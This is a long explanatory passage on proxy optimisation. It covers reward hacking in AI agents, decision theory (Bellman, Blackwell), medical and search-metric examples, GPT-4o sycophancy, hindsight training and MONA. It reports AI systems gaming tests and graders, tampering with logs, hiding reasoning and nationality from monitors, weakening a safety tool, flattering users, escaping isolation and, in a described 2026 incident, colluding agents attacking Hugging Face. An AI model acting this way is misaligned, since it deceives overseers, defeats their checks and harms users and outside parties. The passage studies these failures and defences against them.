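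The definitions differ too. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as with the deleted file. Cursor counted retrieved solutions, and Transluce counted misleading claims about success. Gabor and colleagues measured hacking with hidden tests, AI judges, and a check for edits to the test files. The AI judges worked very well in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added little.

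These differences make it hard to say whether the problem is getting better or worse. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen from a public model in that set-up. By December, Gray Swan listed its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, among the models that hack least. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, or the two tests may prompt cheating in different ways. Results are also mixed on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which they mostly hack more, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third in which they hack less.

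A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding its cheating. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so overt, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and said that it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible problems. An experiment that Rogero describes gives this worry some support. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check it for signs of cheating. When researchers also rewarded models for showing no such signs, models could learn to disguise their reasoning and carry on hacking, so the visible reasoning was no longer a good proxy for honest work.

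Reward hacking doesn't always appear when researchers look for it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised it much more easily when the researchers trained them on examples.

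### What else a model learns from reward hacking

The formal results on proxy failure concern losses in the goal the proxy was meant to track. In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that training on a hackable proxy can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The goal was working code and the proxy was the environments' reward, which the model learned to get by cheating.

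It also learned to do things that nobody had trained or told it to do. It pretended to follow safety rules and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. After RLHF, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, which made the problem harder to notice.

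Training instructions that described reward hacking as allowed worked better. The model still hacked but showed far less of the other misbehaviour, which strict warnings against hacking made worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules if it cheats against instructions, but not if it has permission. Anthropic says it already uses the method when training Claude. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why it works, and that other researchers have found gaps in it.

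Because of the hints, the experiment tests what happens after a model has learned to hack, but not how often ordinary training teaches a model to do so. In August 2026 Anthropic reported another experiment, in programming environments with known loopholes. According to Exame (2026), the model learned to exploit the loopholes, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it also broke out of an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials. Exame stresses that the researchers designed the study to look for such behaviour under controlled conditions.

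*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread with a different training method. Models trained on examples of fairly harmless hacks also became more willing to use hacks that cause serious harm and require evading oversight. The paper notes that the models may have recognised that they were in a test. EleutherAI's trouble with Qwen 3 suggests that the spread also depends on the model.

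Training may also teach a model to prioritise what the grader rewards. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers told o3 what users and developers each preferred and what the grading program rewarded, and made the instructions conflict with the grader's criteria. The model strongly favoured the grader's criteria, and more so the longer it had been trained.

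### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills, when a proxy failure spread beyond its own computers. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do by itself within the test, and it used an automatic scorer's verdict as the proxy. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

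Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

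According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked an outside company mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to the test. Agents that already had a way to cheat put enormous effort into learning what the scorer would accept, and almost none of that effort served the purpose of the test.

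The investigators had to reconstruct this motive largely from the agents' own records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. They also worked under terms that OpenAI set. METR states that, apart from the removals its report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

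Rogero thinks training had encouraged the behaviour. For more than two months before the attack, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the weaknesses and carried on training, and within days the agents found another way to communicate. Training strengthens whatever leads to high scores, so it may well have strengthened this behaviour too, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

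The agents responded differently to the same pressure. About 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack, and at least one worked out what another agent was doing, called it malicious and refused to join in.

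## Why can the best next action lead to a worse long-run outcome?

In the Hugging Face incident and the other AI failures so far, a system optimised the wrong number. An agent optimising the right number can also do worse in the long run if it always takes the action that increases that number most now. The contractor choosing between lesson plans had this problem. Staying with plan 3 earned more over five terms, but moving towards plan 8 earned more over six.

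### The Bellman equation

In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out a general way to compare actions that lead to different futures. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′), where *V*(*s*′) is the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′.

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action, *r* is the immediate reward and *γ* is the discount factor. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the most reward the agent can expect from there on. The sum averages *V* over all the situations the action might lead to.

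A greedy choice compares only immediate rewards, as if *γ* were 0. An agent that knows *Q* can also choose by comparing one number per action, but that number includes the rewards that follow. The hard part of calculating *Q* is finding *V*, the value of those later rewards.

Suppose a farmer can plant every field this season (action A) or rest some of them (action B). Action A yields 10 tonnes now but exhausts the soil, so every later season yields 4. Action B yields 6 tonnes now and 7 in every later season. After action A, each season pays 4 and leaves the farmer in the same situation, so *V* = 4 + *γV*, which gives *V* = 4/(1 − *γ*). After action B, the same reasoning gives 7/(1 − *γ*). The two actions are therefore worth

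*Q*(A) = 10 + 4*γ*/(1 − *γ*) and *Q*(B) = 6 + 7*γ*/(1 − *γ*).

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 13 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 406 | 699 |

Action B gives up 4 tonnes now and gains 3 in each later season. B is better when 3*γ*/(1 − *γ*) is more than 4, or *γ* is above 4/7. If the farmer counts a fixed number of seasons without discounting, action A is ahead 14 tonnes to 13 with one later season, and action B is ahead 20 to 18 with two.

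Choosing A isn't always short-sighted. The discount factor can stand for the probability that there will be a next step at all. A tenant farmer with an even chance of losing the lease after each season has a discount factor of 0.5, and for that farmer the full calculation also favours A. (This assumes that each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, since other kinds of discounting can make people reverse their choices as time passes.)

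The farmer doesn't need a precise forecast to choose well. At a discount factor of 0.9, the situation after A is worth 40 and the situation after B is worth 70. B is the better action as long as the situation after it is worth over 4/0.9, or about 4.4, more than the situation after A. A farmer who valued the rested fields at 45 instead of 70 would still correctly choose B. A greedy farmer chooses A because he treats the difference as zero.

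### Blackwell optimality

The answer so far depends on the discount factor, and people may not agree on one. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a criterion in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) that doesn't require choosing one. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor between the threshold and 1. This means it is best for every sufficiently patient agent. For the farmer, choosing B is Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of 4/7.

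Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of situations and actions are finite. The farmer's case shows why. The difference between the two values is

*Q*(B) − *Q*(A) = (7*γ* − 4)/(1 − *γ*),

which changes sign only once, at 4/7. In any finite problem, the difference between the values of two fixed policies is similarly a ratio of two polynomials in *γ*. Unless it is always zero, it can change sign only a finite number of times. There are also only finitely many fixed policies that don't act at random, so there is a last point at which the ranking changes. Whichever policy is best just above that point stays best all the way up to 1.

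Blackwell optimality is a stricter criterion than the long-run average. Suppose action C yields nothing now and 7 tonnes in every later season. Over an infinite future, B and C both average 7 tonnes a season, because a single bad season doesn't change the average. But B's discounted total is 6 tonnes higher at every discount factor, so C is not Blackwell optimal.

A Blackwell optimal policy may be best only when the discount factor is extremely close to 1. If resting the fields raised later harvests from 4 tonnes to only 4.01, resting would still be Blackwell optimal, but it would take 400 later seasons to make up for the 4 tonnes lost at the start. Resting would be the better choice only if the discount factor were above 400/401, or about 0.998. Few farmers should plan that far ahead, and very long horizons can add risks when the forecast or the reward is wrong.

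### When the greedy choice is right

If every available action leads to the same future, the future-value term in the Bellman equation is the same for all of them, so the greedy choice, the action with the highest immediate reward, is optimal. For example, a person choosing between two equally healthy and equally priced lunches can pick the tastier one.

*Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2018) studies a more surprising case. A decision-maker wants to learn an unknown quantity, such as the difference in quality between two election candidates. In each period, he can take a fixed number of observations from several sources. The observations have normally distributed errors, and the sources may share biases. The greedy rule is to take the observations that most reduce his uncertainty this period, as if he would have no later chance to learn.

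This can fail when two sources are much more useful together than apart. An example in one of the paper's footnotes has a quantity *x*, a bias *y* that is independent of it, and three sources:

- source 1 reports *x*/2 plus noise
- source 2 reports *x* + *y* plus noise
- source 3 reports *x* − *y* plus noise.

The noise always has variance 1. Suppose the bias has variance 4. *Precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance, measures how much an observation reveals about *x*. One observation of source 1 adds 0.25 to the precision, and one of source 2 or 3 adds 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The greedy rule therefore picks source 1 in the first period and, for the same reason, in every later period.

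But averaging one observation from source 2 with one from source 3 cancels the bias. Together they add 2 to the precision, compared with 0.5 for two observations from source 1. After 100 observations, the greedy rule has added 25, while alternating between sources 2 and 3 has added 100. A greedy decision-maker never finds the better plan because its first step always looks slightly worse.

If he could take two observations per period, the greedy rule would choose the useful pair immediately. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis proved more generally that, when the decision-maker needs every source to learn the answer exactly, the greedy rule is optimal from the start if he takes enough observations in each period. The example above doesn't meet their condition, because source 1 would eventually be enough by itself. The greedy rule is also optimal from the start, for any number of observations per period,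 if using one source doesn't change how the others compare with each other.

In nearly all the remaining cases without redundant sources, the best plan becomes greedy after a finite number of periods. As observations accumulate, the decision-maker learns about the shared biases as well as the quantity itself. The sources then provide nearly independent information, so the best next observation is usually part of the best next pair. The plan eventually becomes greedy for any discount factor and however the decision-maker will use the information.

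The number of observations needed may be large. For three unrelated sources under standard assumptions, the paper's general formula gives 84 observations per period. The formula guarantees only that this number is sufficient, and one observation per period is already enough when the sources are unrelated.

The result also depends on the decision-maker's choice of source affecting only what he knows. The choice must not use up money he needs later or change the quantity he is studying, and he must receive no payoff until the end. Many real problems don't meet these conditions. For example, a farmer who exhausts the soil has changed his situation, and he can't reverse the damage by learning more.

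### How badly a greedy choice can fail

A start-up can fail before its cheapest strategy has had time to work. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (Wang, 2026) models a firm whose value rises on average but fluctuates at random. Investors pay a reward if the value reaches a milestone, but if it first falls to a lower limit, the firm closes and gets nothing. At every moment the founder chooses between activities, such as different kinds of marketing, that differ in cost, average growth and volatility.

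The greedy founder always uses the activity that produces the most growth per unit of cost. In Wang's numerical example, the firm closes at 0, the milestone is 10 and the reward is also 10. There are three activities. Their *steadiness* here is twice the average growth divided by the variance of the fluctuations, and the last column follows from the model's formulas:

| Activity | Growth per unit of cost | Steadiness | Chance of reaching the milestone from 0.75, using only this activity |
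|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 1 | 53% |
| 3 | 13.3 | 4 | 95% |

The greedy founder always chooses activity 1. The best policy uses activity 3 while the firm's value is below about 2.2, activity 2 from there to 4.3, and activity 1 above that. Starting from 0.75, the greedy founder can expect to earn 1.6 after costs, compared with 9.0 under the best policy. The greedy founder's expected costs are about 0.5 lower, but the expected reward is nearly 8 lower. Wang's text places this gap of 7.4 at a firm value of 0.08, but the example's parameters place it at about 0.75.

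Most of the loss comes from ignoring the chance of closing. A founder who always used activity 3, the least cost-effective of the three, would still expect 8.8 from the same starting point. The penalty for being greedy is also much smaller for a firm that is already safe, only about 0.7 at a value of 8.

Wang proved that the greedy founder can lose a share of the reward arbitrarily close to 100%, depending on the combination of activities and the starting value. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real founders face such combinations. The greedy policy is optimal if one activity is both the steadiest and the most cost-effective, and the milestone is close enough to the lower limit, given the size of the reward.

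Looking ahead can also favour taking more risk. When the milestone is very far away compared with the reward, the costs of staying in business matter more, so the best policy near the lower limit is the riskier one, because it determines sooner whether the firm succeeds or fails.

### A heart drug that fixed the wrong thing

Outside such models, people rarely observe the long-run outcome when they have to decide. They rely on a measure that responds sooner, so they can end up both optimising the wrong proxy and planning over a short horizon.

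In the 1980s, doctors often gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing these beats saved lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

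Before the main comparison, the researchers tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. The short-run measure had therefore already improved in everyone who went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to keep taking an effective drug and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, the results were:

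| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths came from the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. Because the researchers assigned the treatments at random, differences between the patients are very unlikely to explain the result. Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure.

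The doctors needed a count of deaths and a comparison group, as well as more time. A later phase of the trial tested a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who were not. The harm could appear almost as quickly as the benefit, but a doctor who looked only at a patient's heart trace would have seen an improvement. No single doctor would have treated enough patients to notice the difference in deaths, so detecting it took a trial.

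### Worse search results that earned more money

Online companies can run randomised experiments on millions of people, but they still have to decide what to measure. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, and Bing used both as important measures of success.

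People probably searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. A company that chose whichever version raised these two numbers would have made its search engine worse. Kohavi and colleagues expected users to abandon such a search engine in the long run, but the experiment was too short to show whether they would.

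They explained the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × number of users.

A session is a period of searching that ends after half an hour of inactivity. A rise in sessions per user is good because it means people come back more often. A rise in queries per session is often bad because people may need more attempts to find something. In an invented example, 100 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 2,000 queries. If bad results cause them to make 2.5 queries per session but have only nine sessions, the total rises by 12.5% to 2,250, even though people are using the search engine less often.

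Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as a main measure. It can still be measured within weeks, but it is closer to what the company wants in the long run. However, it is hard to measure precisely. Few changes affect it much, and running an experiment for longer reduces the uncertainty surprisingly little.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Chatbot developers face a similar temptation, because users judge an answer long before they find out whether it was any good. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

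OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which the model's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

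Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

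OpenAI's account is candid, and the company had little reason to invent mistakes. But it is the company's early assessment of its own failure, and it gives no measurements of how much more sycophantic the model became. OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the account how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. The account is stronger evidence that a release can look good in evaluations and A/B tests and still go wrong within days if none of them tracks the behaviour that gets worse.

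### What sycophancy does to users

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattering answers from AI have effects beyond making people feel better. Their *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also measured how common such answers were. Across 11 language models, including GPT-4o, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

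In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The conversation lasted eight rounds. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The figures below compare the sycophantic version with the other one:

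| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Even so, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% better. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A developer who trained on these ratings would make the chatbot more sycophantic, even though sycophancy left users less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

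Some participants believed the advice came from a person, while others knew it came from an AI. Those who knew trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling the advice as AI-generated is unlikely to solve the problem.

The evidence that sycophancy changes people's immediate judgements is strong, because Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random and found the same pattern three times. The evidence about long-run harm is weaker. Participants reported their intentions straight after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether friendships suffered months later. In the live chat, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so a participant who felt less need to apologise may sometimes have been right. The experiments also compared endorsement with criticism, with no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the criticism making people more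 willing to apologise.

The results also raise a problem for OpenAI's plan, announced in its first explanation, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. At Bing, return visits were a useful correction because people tend to leave a search engine that doesn't help them. But if people are more likely to return to a chatbot that flatters them, counting return visits would reward flattery. People may also stay satisfied with bad advice for years if they never learn what better advice would have done for them, so measuring satisfaction later may not remove the bias.

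### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to ask people to rate the advice only after they know how things turned out. Doing this for real would be slow, and sometimes unethical, because people would suffer the consequences of bad advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a variation on RLHF.

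The main test case is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution and can't see the specifications, but the chatbot can. The *true utility* is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a television without 8K. If they buy one with 8K, it is the price of the cheapest 8K model divided by the price they paid, so paying twice as much as necessary gives 0.5.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and the utility is 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that one of them does, and the customer buys it, expecting a utility of up to 1. If the customer rates the conversation at that moment, the dishonest chatbot will probably get the higher rating. If the customer rates it after the television arrives, they know that the utility is −1, and the honest chatbot does better.

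An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation by what it says. In RLHS, a separate simulation produces the outcome without using the chatbot's claims about the product. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to create false hopes, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by describing it well.

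They trained small language models in both ways, with a larger model playing the part of the customer. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose. They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom talked to each version:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
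|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why a developer can miss the problem. People liked the two chatbots about equally right after talking to them, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. Yet the first chatbot's customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

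The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. In tests of whether a model makes things up, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and was 0.43 with immediate ratings. A measure of sycophancy changed little, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight training and rising to 0.700 with immediate ratings.

Shopping is an unusually easy case for this method. The consequence arrives in one step, a list of specifications shows whether the television is suitable, and the participants weren't spending their own money on something they needed. The simulation is still a proxy. Although the chatbot can't use persuasion to improve the simulated outcome, training could favour any advice whose consequences the simulation consistently overrates. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. The consequences of advice about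 a quarrel with a friend are much harder to simulate than those of buying a television, because the friend's reaction may take months to unfold and there is no specification to check it against.

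## Is it safer to optimise over a short horizon or a long one?

Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after they know the consequences lengthens its horizon, because its reward depends on what happens later. This catches delayed harm that a short horizon misses. But an agent rewarded for later outcomes can also learn a multi-step plan that only makes those outcomes look good, and people may not understand the plan well enough to object. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that rewarding only the final result leaves every earlier step unconstrained.

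Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to shorten the agent's horizon while still taking the future into account. Their paper, *MONA*, is named for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. The agent optimises one step at a time, and an *overseer*, the person or model that scores its steps, provides the foresight.

### Multi-step reward hacking

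In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the high reward. For example, blocking a security camera earns a thief nothing until he also takes the money.

Multi-step reward hacking is usually harder to catch than the single-step kind. Each step may look harmless, and an early step can damage the checks on later ones. Long strategies can also lead to situations that the people judging them have never seen. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is only a proxy, a baffling strategy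 that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the proxy, and people can't always tell which.

### How MONA works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future rewards, as in the Bellman equation. MONA replaces the second part with a forecast, so the agent maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *r*ᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action led to.

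The agent therefore gains nothing at this step by preparing a reward hack for a later one. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this, in which an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate situation, its reward and its approval. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

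How well the agent performs depends on the forecasts. If they equal the true future value under the best policy, the MONA formula becomes the Bellman equation and the agent finds the best policy. If they equal the value of letting an expert take over after this step, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. Suppose the expert usually chooses an action that leads to a total reward of 5, but a different action would lead to 6 if the expert took over afterwards. A MONA agent would choose the second action and get 6, while an agent that imitates the expert would get 5.

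### The three tasks

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward at the second step could influence what the agent learned to do at the first.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program and was scored mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent had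 the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They acknowledge that this may have subtly affected what it learned.

The second task involved loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality every time, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. The agent scored 1 for a "correct" decision and −1 for any other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

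The ordinary agent scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4, and the swap did not change it.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to pass itself hidden information, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid the nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

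The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a grid of 16 squares. The designers want the agent to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. An agent that pushes in one box after five moves earns 0.95. If it first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes in both boxes, taking perhaps 15 moves, it earns 1.85. The designers' true preference assigns −1 to the second box, so the longer plan is worth −0.15 to them.

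The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. In a harder version, where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents could have longer horizons before they started cheating. To choose a safe horizon this way, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes, which is rarely possible.

### When the overseer's foresight is poor

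Real overseers can't forecast perfectly. In the two language-model tasks the forecasts were crude, since the scorer ignored how much the tests covered and the monitor looked only for nationality. For the camera game, Farquhar and colleagues started with perfect forecasts and added random errors. The fully myopic agent then did the task less reliably, but even with large errors there was a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

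Approval mattered mainly because it helped agents solve the game. Agents that received no approval needed a longer horizon to solve it at all, though they cheated less than agents that received very noisy approval. The errors in approval were random in these tests. An overseer who consistently overrates one kind of action could be more dangerous, because the agent would learn to take that kind of action.

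Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal forecasts with learned ones. Two simple models estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The table sets his best result beside figures he took from the data released with the original work:

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval |
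|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

As Heath acknowledges, the 0% in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom pushes in one box has little opportunity to push in two. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agents might have become competent or learned to cheat.

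Heath's work is also limited as a replication. He reran the simpler version of the game, but for the neural-network version he checked the released results rather than repeating the full training. He didn't test the programming or loan tasks.

### Why approval must not come from outcomes

An overseer who doubts their own forecasts might prefer to try the action and observe the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer being trained and let it decide on the loan. They used the score of that decision as approval for the summary, but the agent still optimised only one step.

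The agent's summaries again revealed the applicant's hidden nationality. A negative summary of an English applicant made the other model more likely to reject the loan. The rejection scored well, and the agent received that score as approval for its summary, whether or not anyone found the summary sensible. Optimising one step at a time protects against multi-step hacks only if the reward for that step doesn't already include the payoff from later steps.

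Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The safest method is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out anything beyond their own abilities. Farquhar and colleagues expect most cases to suit a looser rule, under which overseers judge how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Asking better forecasters is riskier. Traders in a prediction market on the loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well. Approval depends most on outcomes when the overseer waits for the real outcome and passes on its reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

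This conflicts with the hindsight training that Liang, Hu and colleagues used for their shopping chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight, and would handle flattery and other single-step hacks in other ways. Each method suits the task its developers tested. The shopping chatbot couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution, so the later outcome was a good check on its claims. In the loan task, the outcome score was flawed, and using it rewarded discrimination.

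### Good plans that the overseer rejects

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

Suppose an overseer correctly forecasts that a familiar plan is worth 6. An unfamiliar plan would earn a measured reward of 10, but the overseer forecasts only 3, so a MONA agent chooses the familiar one. If the 10 is genuine, that choice loses 4 points. If the 10 comes from a flaw in the proxy and the unfamiliar plan is really worth −5, the choice avoids a loss of 11. With these numbers, rejecting the unfamiliar plan is right unless the chance that the 10 is genuine exceeds 11/15, or about 73%. The case for MONA is strongest when nobody can estimate that chance well, since a developer who could would have little need for it.

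MONA also does not address reward hacking that takes only one step, such as flattery. In the programming task, the agent could still have written a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes MONA among its methods, but warns that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval.

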